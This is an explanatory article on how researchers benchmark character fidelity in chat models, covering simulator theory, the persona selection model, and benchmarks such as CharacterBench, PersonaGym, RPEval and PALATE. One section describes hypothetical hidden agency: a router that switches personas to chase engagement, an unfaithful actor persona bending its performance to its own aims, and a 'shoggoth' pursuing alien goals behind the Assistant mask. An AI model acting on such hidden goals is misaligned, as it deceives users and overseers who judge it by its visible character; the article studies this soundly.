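# Benchmarks of role-play and character fidelity in chat models

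## What is a chat model doing when it plays a character?

A role-play benchmark tests how faithfully a chat model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, plays an assigned character. The character may be a historical person, a figure from a novel, or someone invented for the test. Researchers measure this faithfulness, called character fidelity, by checking whether the model's replies fit a written profile of the character, keep to what the character could know, and sound like the character. Makers of games and companion apps want character fidelity for commercial reasons. It also bears on what a chat model is, because on one influential account a chat model plays a character even when nobody has asked it to.

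In an example from *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), the prompt contains an instruction to continue as Selene Orrick, the dialogue so far, and a profile describing her as a fiercely inquisitive woman who studies the geology of other worlds. One model gave her the thought "The resonance frequency matches the Proxima lattice—this is no coincidence", which reflects her expertise, her curiosity, and her wish to find the source of a signal. The profile supplied the facts about Selene, but the knowledge of how such a person would think and talk must have come from the model's training. People disagree about which part of training it came from, and about whether anything besides the character of Selene shapes the reply.

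### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Formally, the resulting base model is a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), over the next token given all the tokens so far. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) calls this autoregressive sampling. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out that, with enough representative text and training to convergence, the model's distribution approaches that of the human continuations in the corpus.

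Much of that text is by people and about people, so predicting it well requires some model of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story generated by the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. A predictor that didn't track what David wants or what Linda doesn't know would do badly on such a story.

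The predictor has to track what is usually called a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines this as the set of latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, provided their values stay the same. Because these characteristics are stable, a model that infers them from a speaker's first lines can better predict the lines that follow.

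One can write the idea as a mixture. Let k range over possible speakers, let c be the text so far, and let u be the next utterance:

P(u | c) = Σₖ P(k | c) · P(u | k, c)

P(k | c) is the probability that speaker k is talking, and it shifts with every new line of context. P(u | k, c) is the probability that this speaker would say u. A prompt that describes Selene Orrick raises P(k | c) for speakers like her. The formula describes an ideal predictor, and a real network need not contain anything like a list of speakers.

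A base model can therefore already play characters if it is given the right document to continue. Shanahan and colleagues describe a program that puts a hidden preamble before the conversation and alternates the user's text with the model's. The preamble is written like a play script, with a description of the character, some sample dialogue, and a name followed by a colon as the cue to speak. Marks and colleagues recall that Askell and colleagues built a rudimentary assistant this way in 2021, by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant" before the user's request.

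Today's products rely on post-training as well as a script. Post-training turns a base model into a chat model, usually through a combination of methods. In one of these, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect dialogues with good replies and train the model to predict those replies, using the same prediction objective as the base model's training.

Preference optimisation works from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose steps *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* sets out, annotators look at pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then tunes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. Given a prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, it adjusts the model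 π so as to reduce

−log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy. Put in words, the preferred reply has to gain more probability than the rejected one, measured against where each started.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, the replies are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or from a mechanical check, such as whether code passes its tests. Long training of the second kind produces reasoning-trained models, which write out lengthy reasoning before they answer. Both preference optimisation and reinforcement learning favour replies that are good in some respect, whether or not a human writer would have produced them. Much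 of the disagreement about what chat models are stems from this departure from prediction.

Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues between a user and an Assistant, and developers want the Assistant to behave predictably and speak in one consistent voice. The resulting default character is the assistant persona. An assigned character like Selene is added to it, usually through a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a model's expression of a persona p as the average of a score sₚ(x, y) over the replies y that the model generates from a system prompt c and a situation x in which p could show itself. The average may be low under the default Assistant prompt and high when c requests p. A fidelity score has the same basic form.

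Papers on role-play often use "base model" to mean whatever model their own training started from. In the Selene example, the "base model" is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that had already been through post-training.

### The simulator idea

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, a pseudonymous writer called janus published the essay "Simulators". Writers on AI safety had spent years sorting hypothetical AIs into kinds, such as agents that pursue goals and oracles that answer questions, and arguing over which was safest. *Janus simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that janus argued GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, fit none of these kinds. The essay instead treats the network as a general rule for continuing text, called the simulator, and the characters in the text as its simulacra. Janus compared GPT to the laws of physics, which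 have no wishes even though some of the animals they govern do. The question of whether GPT has goals is therefore unclear until one specifies whether it is about the simulator or a character.

Shanahan and colleagues brought the idea into the academic literature, with two changes of emphasis. They recommended describing chatbots in terms of "role-play", so that people can say the character "believes" or "wants" something without applying those words literally to the network. They also warned that the term suggests an actor who has studied one part in advance. They considered improvised theatre a closer comparison, because the model maintains a distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation so far and narrows it as the conversation goes on.

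Their illustration is the game of twenty questions. Ask a chatbot to think of an object, put yes-or-no questions to it, then give up and ask for the answer. It will name something that fits everything it has said. Now regenerate that last reply. Sometimes a different object appears, and it fits equally well. A player who had settled on an object at the start could not do this. Shanahan and colleagues think a character is like the object: at any moment the text so far is compatible with many versions of Selene, and no single one need have been there from the beginning. (They add that a chatbot with a hidden scratchpad could write its object down and stick to it, so the point concerns the bare procedure.)

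Shanahan and colleagues maintained that the simulator has no beliefs or preferences of its own, even simulated ones, and that it is "role-play all the way down". On this view, users who trick a chatbot into making threats bring out an unpleasant character that the training text made available, not an entity with an agenda. But Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models. They said that it was unclear how fine-tuning by reinforcement learning affected their account, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra might start to break down. That reservation applies to most role-play benchmarks, because they mostly test chat models.

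### The persona selection model

The later account by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, all writing for Anthropic, is an attempt to extend the simulator idea through post-training. They claim no originality for the ingredients. Their formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* has four parts:

1. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas. Implicit in it are various hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, or rude, or manipulative.
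2. Post-training updates this distribution and treats each training example as evidence. If the Assistant gives reply y to prompt x, hypotheses that predicted y gain weight and hypotheses that predicted the opposite lose it.
3. The outcome is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation continue to affect which Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's traits are a key determinant of what the product does. A good way to predict its behaviour is to ask what the Assistant would do.

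The second part is Bayes' rule, P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) · P(y | x, h), where h is a hypothesis about the Assistant. If developers reward curt answers, they raise the weight of every kind of Assistant who would be curt, so the model also picks up other habits of curt people. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion piece, states the core claim less technically. It says that post-training refines the Assistant roughly within the space of existing personas and does not change what sort of thing it is.

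Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the model may slip out of character or simulate the Assistant badly, and that it can acquire new abilities in post-training. For example, no persona in the pretraining text knows the syntax Claude uses to call software tools. When the model learns this syntax, they say it learns that the Assistant knows it. One could describe almost any new skill this way, which makes their theory harder to refute than its four-part statement suggests.

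Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, see a real shift from the simulator framework, in which characters are numerous and fleeting and none has special standing, to the persona selection model, in which post-training has concentrated most of the probability around one privileged persona, the Assistant. Nostalgebraist's essay *the void* is part of the same shift. One commenter took its core insight to be that the Assistant began as a highly underspecified character, which people's remarks about language models then partly filled in. Beckmann and Butlin reserve "persona" for stable profiles that can be identified again in other contexts, and they allow that many characters a model can play may not qualify.

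Selene Orrick probably would not. Marks and colleagues say little about assigned characters, and their theory can accommodate her in at least two ways. Her profile might shift the distribution from the Assistant to her, as a script would with a base model. Or the Assistant might remain and play her, like a courteous professional reading the part of a murderer. We would then expect some of the Assistant's manners to show through.

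### A weak claim and a strong claim

People who call a chat model a simulator often assert two things together, and they are better kept apart.

The weak claim is that chat models play characters using an ability to simulate them that was learned in pretraining and survives post-training. The alternative is that post-training builds, or rebuilds, role-play as a skill. Industry practice makes this alternative somewhat plausible. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) accepts that general models can manage basic role-play from a prompt, but argues that immersive applications still need a dedicated model that stays in character without careful prompt-writing and has the fictional world's facts in its parameters. In the Selene example, the ordinary chat model's reply was fluent and suited the scene but contained little that was particular to her. The paper attributes this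 to ordinary instruction tuning, which never explicitly rewards a model for using the character's profile, and adds a round of reinforcement learning that does. *RoleCDE* (2026) likewise uses supervised fine-tuning and DPO to train chat models to make decisions in character.

The need for extra training doesn't show whether that training creates an ability or makes the model use an existing one more reliably, since the replies could look the same either way. The training could also do something in between. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* argues that post-training removes a base model's natural flexibility in taking on a personality that suits the context. If that is right, the original ability might survive in a weakened form, and role-play training would partly restore it.

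Marks and colleagues give a general reason to expect post-training to reuse the base model's ability to represent characters. A base model can already represent many characters pursuing goals in varied circumstances, and post-training mostly requires behaviour that some human-like character could plausibly show, so adapting these representations is the easy solution. Marks and colleagues suspect that deep learning favours easy solutions, much as evolution reshaped one ancestral forelimb into wings and flippers. They accept that the argument may weaken as post-training grows.

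The strong claim is that a chat model is still essentially a predictor, with no goals beyond those of the characters it produces. On rival views, some agent uses the machinery that produces characters to pursue goals of its own. Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred outcomes. Reinforcement learning can produce this without any personas, since networks that started from random weights reached superhuman play at chess and Go without learning from human games. Chat models could therefore also develop agency of this kind, independent of any persona, because their post-training includes a good deal of reinforcement learning.

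The weak claim can be true while the strong claim is false, since an agent with its own purposes could pursue them using intact machinery for playing characters. The persona selection model implies something close to the weak claim, at least for the Assistant. The paper treats the strong claim as an open question, which it discusses in terms of how "exhaustive" the model is.

### From operating system to shoggoth

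Marks and colleagues describe a range of answers to that question. At one end is the operating system view, in which the network is a neutral simulation engine and all the goals belong to the characters it simulates. In a strict version of this view, the network is still a pure predictor after post-training. In a relaxed version, post-training can make light additions, such as a filter on sexual content, as long as they do not amount to a new agent.

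On the router view, post-training adds a mechanism that chooses which persona to present. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged. It might learn to switch personas when it estimates that a user is getting bored. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even though none of its personas does.

On the actor view, another persona lies behind the visible one and plays it. A faithful actor sets its own aims aside while in character, but an unfaithful one changes the performance to serve them, as if an actor playing Hamlet added a plea for higher actors' pay. A variant replaces the actor with an implied author, or just a storyline, that leads a sincerely helpful Assistant towards a bad outcome the Assistant never planned.

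The most extreme view likens the model to a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that is now a popular emblem for language models, usually drawn with a smiling mask. On this view, the network itself is an agent with alien goals. It plays the Assistant because doing so happens to serve those goals, and it could in principle stop.

The shoggoth view contradicts the strong claim, and the router view does so in a limited way. The actor view is literally consistent with the claim, because an actor of this kind is itself a simulated character, but someone who studied only the visible character would still misjudge what the system might do. For safety, that risk of misjudgment matters more than the literal consistency. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* observes that work on the persona might be most of what alignment needs if the operating system view is nearly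 right, but would be insufficient if the shoggoth view is.

Some readers doubt that the range covers the most likely outcome. In the discussion below *The Persona Selection Model*, one commenter argued that heavy reinforcement learning breaks down the distinction between the Assistant and the network, because it makes the network quite different from a text predictor. In this scenario, the character itself gradually turns into something else, without a second agent appearing behind it. Another participant suggested that what remains would descend from the Assistant, as mammalian forelimbs descend from a common structure, but would resemble no persona in the pretraining text. Shanahan and colleagues had mentioned a similar breakdown as a possibility in 2023. If it happens, the strong claim becomes hard even to state, because it assumes that one can distinguish the character from the network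 that produces it.

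## How do the benchmarks test a character?

*CHARACTERBENCH* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests chat models on 3,956 characters. One of them is Dayu, an official of China's ancient Xia Dynasty who tamed floods. The model receives a profile that describes Dayu as a humble, hard-working man who never talks about his private life and knows little of any era but his own. It also receives the start of a conversation in which a user asks Dayu how many waterworks he has led and how to build a dike. The test question that follows is whether he uses computer graphics to design his dikes.

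The reply in this example began "In my era, there were no such devices as computers" and then mentioned wooden rods, ropes and simple measuring instruments. Although the reply sounds like Dayu and rightly denies that he has a computer, the annotators gave it the lowest mark because a man of the Xia Dynasty could not know that a computer is a device.

Zhou and colleagues call the dimension "boundary consistency" and score it on a three-point scale. A reply gets 1 if it oversteps the limits set in the profile, 2 if it stays inside them but dodges the question or doesn't show the limits, and 3 if it stays inside them and shows them. To compare models, they rescale every dimension to five points and average the scores. On the English boundary questions in 2024, Claude 3 Opus averaged 4.45 and the weakest model, Yi 1.5 9B, averaged 3.41.

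The computer question tests Dayu's knowledge boundary. A question about his family would test consistency with his profile, which requires him to refuse. Whether he sounds humble as he refuses is a matter of voice. Role-play benchmarks mostly score these three things, under a confusing variety of names. They differ mainly in the task, which ranges from answering one question to keeping up a long conversation.

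### Single questions

The simplest design puts one question to the character and marks the answer. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) built an early example, RoleBench, in *RoleLLM*, using the scripts of 100 characters, 95 English-speaking and five Chinese. Most of its 168,093 samples are ordinary instructions that the character has to carry out in his or her own manner. For example, when told to count the items in a list of three fruits, Hannibal Lecter answers "Three, my dear" and calls them a charming little selection. Another 20,484 samples concern what the character would know or remember.

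*Beware of Your Po!* (2025) explains RoleBench's three scores, which measure how accurately the model follows the instruction, its knowledge of the role, and its imitation of the character's speaking style. All three count the overlap in wording between the model's answer and a reference answer. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote the references, so the style score measures how closely a model's Hannibal Lecter resembles GPT-4's, and a model that played him better than GPT-4 could lose marks for it. Expert annotators reviewed a sample of the references and found that 77% correctly conveyed the character's style, personality and knowledge.

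PersonaGym, which Samuel and colleagues first released in 2024, swaps film characters for 200 invented personas and puts 10,000 prepared questions to them. An LLM judge marks the answers from 1 to 5 under five rubrics, or marking guides. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which used 50 of the personas to test a cybersecurity model, defines the rubrics:

- Expected action: does the model choose what the persona would do?
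- Action justification: does it defend the choice as the persona would reason?
- Linguistic habits: does it use the persona's tone, jargon and phrasing?
- Persona consistency: does it keep to the persona's attributes under direct questioning?
- Toxicity control: does it avoid harmful content, even when the persona is hostile or volatile?

*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports the published PersonaGym results for ten models. GPT-4.5 scored highest, at 4.51, and Claude 3 Haiku lowest, at 3.64. GPT-4.1 tied with Llama 3 8B, a far weaker model, which is odd if PersonaGym measures how well a model understands people. According to *Beyond Recall*, a model can keep up a persona's manner of speaking without being able to predict what that person would decide. Perhaps the rubrics mostly reward the manner of speaking, and small chat models can already keep that up.

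El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues (2025) designed RPEval, the benchmark in *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models*, so that a program could mark it without a judge. They had GPT-4o describe 3,125 characters, using a generator to choose the names, ages, races and tastes because the model otherwise kept producing the same profiles. Volunteers on an open website answered short scenes as the characters would, and El Boudouri and colleagues kept the scenes on which enough volunteers agreed. In most of the resulting 9,018 scenes, the model being tested has to pick the character's emotion from a list of thirteen or answer a dilemma with yes or no.

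Only 241 scenes test the knowledge boundary, and in these the program checks for words the character should not know. In one, a visitor asks Ilya Petrov, a Russian monk in 1125, who directed the film *Inception*. GPT-4o, playing the monk, named Christopher Nolan, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had him push back his hood and stare. GPT-4o passed 5.81% of these scenes and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 59.75%. Because RPEval weights its three categories equally, these scenes make up a third of the final score despite being under 3% of the total, and they account for almost all of the gap between the two models.

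El Boudouri and colleagues left out speaking style and personality because they judged one exchange too short to assess them. Brevity is the main weakness of single-question tests. They are easy to run and repeat, but they end before the model has time to drift out of character.

### Dialogues to continue

A second design gives the model part of a conversation and has it write the character's next line. *CharacterEval* (Tu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,785 dialogues involving 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts. *CPO* (2025) lists twelve of the benchmark's measures in three groups. These cover general conversation, such as fluency; the character's knowledge, behaviour and way of speaking; and attractiveness, which includes empathy and variety of expression. Among the models of 2024, Tu and colleagues found Chinese ones more promising than GPT-4 at role-play in Chinese.

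A reply in real dialogue may reveal little about a character, a drawback that Zhou and colleagues set out to remedy. Suppose a user says to a character, "You must have sacrificed a lot", and the character replies that it was all worth it. The reply reveals one opinion and nothing about what the character knows, remembers or habitually does. If a trait shows up in only one reply in twenty, a thousand replies yield about fifty usable observations of it, and the judge still has to score the other 950.

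Zhou and colleagues call a dimension *dense* if every reply gives evidence about it, and *sparse* if most replies do not. In CharacterBench, morality and believability are dense. Memory, knowledge, persona and emotion are sparse. For a sparse dimension they construct the test question in steps:

1. Take a fragment of the profile or of the earlier conversation as the target, such as the sentence limiting Dayu's knowledge to his own dynasty.
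2. Write a question in the user's tone that leads the character towards the target.
3. Discard questions that do not fit the conversation.
4. Add the question to the end of the dialogue and let the model reply.

One profile describes a fraudulent fortune-teller who packs up his stall as soon as anyone exposes him. The user asks what he would do if he were exposed, and the model, playing the fortune-teller, replies that he would get a scolding at most. The reply suits his personality, but it contradicts both the profile and his statement a few lines earlier that he would move on and cheat people elsewhere, and it received the lowest mark. A conversation without targeted questions might never have revealed the contradiction.

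The targeted questions expose faults. Annotators marked 22,859 replies from seven models. They gave the lowest mark to about 42% of the replies on factual accuracy and 39% of those on the knowledge boundary, compared with 13% of replies to questions that a language model wrote about a character's attributes.

The factual accuracy questions test what a model learned about a character in training, rather than how well it uses the profile. For these questions, Zhou and colleagues use real celebrities and historical figures and give the model only a brief description, withholding the detailed facts. In one item, the emperor asks Deng Shichang, a Qing Dynasty naval officer, which ship he commanded. The prompt doesn't contain the correct answer, the *Zhiyuan*, and the model playing Deng named the *Dingyuan* instead. The best model averaged only 3.00 out of 5 on factual accuracy.

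CharacterBench is less informative about voice. It includes speaking style under "behaviour consistency", and some items replace those in a profile with one of 130 newly written habits to test whether the model adopts it. But the prompt for general-purpose models limits each reply to fifteen words, which leaves very little room for a distinctive way of talking.

### Interviews and acted scenes

A model can get a character's facts and voice right but the temperament wrong. InCharacter, from 2024, tests temperament by interviewing 32 fictional characters. According to the survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), it takes its questions from psychological tests and checks whether the character steadily shows traits such as openness and conscientiousness over several turns. The benchmark's main lesson, according to *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and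 colleagues, 2026), is that imitating a character's language is not enough.

Zhou and colleagues decided against using personality tests in CharacterBench, arguing that such tests need a very well-rounded profile and standardised conditions. Their argument seems right for an invented character like Selene Orrick. Her profile describes her as fiercely inquisitive, but it provides no correct answer to questions about how much she worries or whether she enjoys parties.

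*PICon* (2026) tests persona agents through an interrogation of fifty questions, ten to get acquainted and forty main ones. It measures the internal, external and retest consistency of agents from eight sources, including Character.ai, and compares them with 63 human participants. People also contradict themselves, so the human group is needed to judge how consistent a convincing character should be.

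Some benchmarks have characters act in scenes to test how they behave, rather than interviewing them about themselves. CoSER, a 2025 project with more than 17,700 characters from novels, uses "given-circumstance acting", in which the model receives the plot situation and the characters' motives and produces their behaviour. *CharacterBox* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) adds a narrator, a second program that coordinates the characters and changes the scene around them.

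Shi and colleagues build on CharacterBox in PersonaArena, but they object to using famous characters. They argue that models may have memorised these characters and that characters in novels and films are exaggerated, so a model that plays Sherlock Holmes well may not play ordinary people well. They started from the blog posts of some 19,000 users and had a language model replace private details and infer each writer's background, personality, values, interests and experiences. This produced a bank of 1,000 personas. A model cannot play one of these by recalling a film, although old blog posts may well be in its training data too.

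In each PersonaArena scene, the model under test plays the protagonist. Another model, Qwen3-32B, plays two or three supporting characters and manages the scene. After every round, it checks whether the protagonist has revealed something in each of the five areas of the persona. It ends the scene when most or all areas have appeared or when further rounds add nothing new. Zhou and colleagues address the problem of sparse traits by asking a question aimed at the trait, while Shi and colleagues let the scene run until the trait appears. Their method is closer to real conversation, but it makes the test depend on how well the supporting characters are played. When they replaced the supporting characters' model with GPT-4.1, scores rose slightly and the pattern across scenes stayed much the same.

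### Conversations with a user

*CPO* warns that supplying a ready-made dialogue may bias a test's result, because the model did not write the character's earlier lines. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*. They took five real conversations of more than twenty turns and prepared two further versions of each, one with better lines for the character and one with worse. The user's lines and the events stayed the same. Four models then continued all three versions. On a five-point scale, their continuations scored about 0.21 higher after the improved lines than after the originals, and about 0.13 lower after the degraded lines.

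The shifts are small, but large enough to matter when the leading models' scores differ by a few hundredths. A network that infers the speaker from the text so far would likely produce such shifts. A fixed dialogue therefore measures how well a model continues a character someone else has established, which is easier or harder than establishing one, depending on who wrote the earlier turns.

*RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) scripts the user's lines but leaves all of the character's replies to the model being tested. It has 80 characters and 8,156 user lines, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted and human inspectors checked. The model answers each line in turn, and its earlier replies stay in the conversation. Some characters are celebrities or fictional figures. Others were invented for the benchmark, including a few abstract ones with no name.

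The lines reflect five user motives. Some users are curious about the character, and some want help that suits it, such as philosophical guidance from Socrates. Others mention preferences in passing and expect the character to remember them. The rest raise offensive topics or try to break the illusion by asking which company developed the character. Because the lines are scripted, the user cannot react to the character's replies, even to answer a question from Socrates.

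PALATE, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, tests role-playing models with simulated users. Five volunteers chatted with role-playing models for about a thousand turns each and rated their satisfaction as they went. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of a chat model, Qwen3.5-35B, on each volunteer's side of the conversations. These five simulators talk freely with the model under test, starting from a character's opening line, and can end the conversation themselves. The benchmark has 300 character profiles. The main evaluation uses ten of them, and each simulator talks to each model twice per character.

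Zhu and colleagues tested the simulators by having a judge compare a real user's next message with a simulated one and guess which was human. A perfect imitation would fool the judge half the time. The simulators, each fine-tuned on about a thousand turns of one person's chat, did so in 56% of cases. Chat models without this training imitated users poorly. The same model fooled the judge in 0.2% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 24% when its prompt included a profile of the user. Such fast improvement suggests that the training drew on abilities the model already had, though the experiment was not designed to show where they came from.

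PALATE scores each conversation in three ways. The generic score rates individual replies, the session score rates the whole conversation for qualities such as stability of the persona and development of the plot, and the personalised score estimates how much that particular user would have enjoyed it. The personalised score is less closely tied to fidelity, because a user might well prefer a charming Dayu who knows about computers to a more faithful one.

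### Different tests under the same names

The labels of eight of these benchmarks map onto profile, knowledge and voice roughly as follows.

| Benchmark | Consistency with the profile | Knowledge | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoleBench | no separate score | role-specific knowledge | speaking style |
| PersonaGym | expected action, action justification, persona consistency | no separate score | linguistic habits |
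| RPEval | emotional understanding, decision-making, moral alignment | in-character consistency | no separate score |
| CharacterEval | persona behaviour | knowledge exposure, accuracy, hallucination | persona utterance |
| CharacterBench | attribute and behaviour consistency | fact accuracy, boundary consistency | part of behaviour consistency |
| InCharacter | personality traits | no separate score | no separate score |
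| RMTBench | character understanding | character maintenance | part of emotional expression |
| PersonaArena | behavioural accuracy, personality traits | knowledge accuracy | part of emotional expression |

The meaning of "consistency" varies especially widely between benchmarks. In PersonaGym, it means answering questions about oneself correctly, and in RPEval it means showing no knowledge of things the character couldn't know about, such as Christopher Nolan. RMTBench's "character maintenance" is narrower and covers only whether the character admits to being an AI.

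The knowledge column also combines two demands. A model playing Deng Shichang has to know the name of his ship but must not show knowledge of aircraft carriers. More knowledge helps a model meet the first demand but can make it fail the second. RoleBench scores only the first, so it does not detect the failure behind GPT-4o's poor result in RPEval.

Some dimensions have little to do with the character. PersonaGym scores toxicity control, RMTBench scores security, and CharacterBench has two measures of morality. For one of the two, "morality robustness", Zhou and colleagues write immoral traits into the profile and reward the model for upholding good morals anyway, so a faithful performance loses marks. El Boudouri and colleagues instead require moral decisions to fit the character's own ethics, and one of their characters is Simon Hayes, a detective who plants evidence to win his cases. A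 model that upholds good morals whatever the profile says therefore gains marks on the first benchmark and loses them on the second. Scoring toxicity, security and good morals may be sensible for a product, but it rewards the restraint of the assistant persona, and CharacterBench includes its morality measures in the same average as fidelity to the profile.

### The newest results

Most of the published scores are for models that have since been superseded. RoleBench's own results are from 2023, and those of CharacterEval and CharacterBench are from 2024. The newest models tested are GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on RPEval, models from early 2025 on RMTBench, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 in PersonaGym's main table. These older benchmarks have no published scores for the frontier models of 2026, though researchers still use some of them on other kinds of model. *PsyAgent* (2026) applies PersonaGym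 to four small open models, with a different judge from the original, and *Character-R1* (2026) uses CharacterBench to evaluate a newly trained role-play model.

In PersonaArena's results from May 2026, GPT-5.1 averaged 3.96 out of 5, GPT-4.1 3.95 and DeepSeek-V3.2 3.90. The 0.01 gap between the first two is far smaller than the standard deviation of GPT-4.1's score, which was 0.14, and each run uses only ten of the thousand personas. Within the Qwen3 family, scores rose with size, from 3.09 at 1.7 billion parameters to 3.81 at 32 billion. Shi and colleagues take this as support for the benchmark's reliability, but scores would also rise with size if they largely reflected general ability.

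PALATE, from July 2026, tests more recent models than the other benchmarks. GPT-5.5 was the judge. The table shows the two highest-scoring models, four other general models, and the two that were trained with a focus on role-play.

| Model | Generic (of 5) | Session (of 5) | Overall (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.73 | 4.18 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.57 | 4.32 | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.50 | 4.02 | 82.9 |
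| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.53 | 3.85 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 4.28 | 3.42 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.10 | 3.57 | 75.8 |
| MiniMax M2-her | 3.30 | 2.80 | 62.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-3.1-70B | 2.86 | 2.23 | 54.6 |

GPT-5.4 scored highest on single replies and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whole conversations. No model suited every simulated user. Qwen3-Max, for example, scored highest with the first but ranked sixth of these eight models with the fourth. Zhu and colleagues warn that small gaps between the top models, and session scores in particular, depend on the judge.

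More surprisingly, CoSER-70B, which was trained on CoSER's scenes from novels, came last of the sixteen candidates. Yet Wang, Chen and Xiao report that it chose correctly 93.47% of the time on LifeChoice, a test of which decision a character in a novel makes, and that it beat GPT-4o in some respects. Its age explains part of the contrast, since it builds on a Llama model from 2024. The tasks are also very different, because a model taking LifeChoice picks a decision the novelist has already made, while here it has to hold a stranger's interest for a whole conversation without a plot.

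Zhou and colleagues had found something similar in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus beat four models built for role-play. General chat models evidently do not need specialised role-play training to play characters comparatively well. This fits the weak claim, though the general models in both comparisons had also been through extensive post-training.

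## Can the scores be trusted?

Human annotators marked Dayu down for knowing that a computer is a device. PALATE used GPT-5.5 as the judge, and it scored another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, narrowly above Claude Sonnet 4.6. How much such a lead means depends on how accurately the judge identifies good role-play, and on whether the scores were given for good role-play or for something else.

### Ways of marking a performance

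Researchers check other methods against human ratings, since the aim is usually a character that people find convincing. But people are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, had two psychology graduate students who knew the Harry Potter series well compare pairs of replies. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement) was 0.42 on one task and 0.31 on the other. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, asked six annotators only which of two sentences showed more of a given personality trait. Agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 on a similar scale. These pairs were easier by design, because a model had already scored the two sentences differently. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the disagreement comes from asking people to judge a whole reply.

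In CharacterEval, Tu and colleagues replaced human raters with a reward model trained on human ratings. The reward model is cheap to run, but it outputs scores without explanations, and it was trained on replies from models that are now old.

Multiple-choice benchmarks such as LifeChoice don't need a judge. However, recognising the right decision in a list is easier than producing it unprompted. Shin and colleagues doubt that results from closed questions apply to free writing, because earlier studies found that a model's answers change with the format of the question.

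Most recent benchmarks use an LLM judge, which either marks a reply against a rubric or picks the better of two replies. Judges that compare replies tend to favour whichever is in a particular position, so for the benchmark RoleAgentBench, Peng and Chen ran every comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only if the same reply won both times. The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Their prompt includes the sentence "The more distinctive the speaking style, the better" and calls for as much character-related knowledge as possible. A short, plain reply that suits a taciturn character would presumably lose to a talkative, exaggerated one.

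Moral RolePlay, a benchmark that compares how well models play heroes and villains, uses a system of deductions. Its score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the total of all points deducted for lapses, Dₘ is the largest single deduction, and T is the number of turns the character takes. Suppose a character speaks six times and has two lapses, which cost 3 points and 1 point. Then D is 4 and Dₘ is 3, and the score is 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6. If the same character commits the same two lapses over ten turns, the last term rises to 1.5 and the score to 4.2.

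The turn term is sensible because a character with more lines has more chances to slip. But once the worst lapse is past, a character who loses less than 0.3 points per turn raises the score simply by continuing to talk. A flawless character with six turns would score 5.9, above the nominal maximum, unless a cap applies. The term cancels out when two models speak for the same number of turns, so it doesn't affect comparisons at equal length. At unequal lengths, a gap of 0.6 may come entirely from four extra turns.

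### Does the judge know who is speaking?

A judge that scores how well a model plays Ron Weasley should be able to tell Ron from Hermione. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether LLM judges can identify which character is speaking. Each item gives the judge a line from a named character, a reply from an unnamed one, and profiles of the candidates for the unnamed speaker, usually four. The judge divides its confidence among the candidates. Most of the dialogue comes from 771 English novels. The rest comes from Chinese screenplays and from videos in which an expert explains a subject to listeners ranging from a child to a fellow expert. For the novels and screenplays, the wrong candidates are the characters whose profiles are most similar to the correct speaker's.

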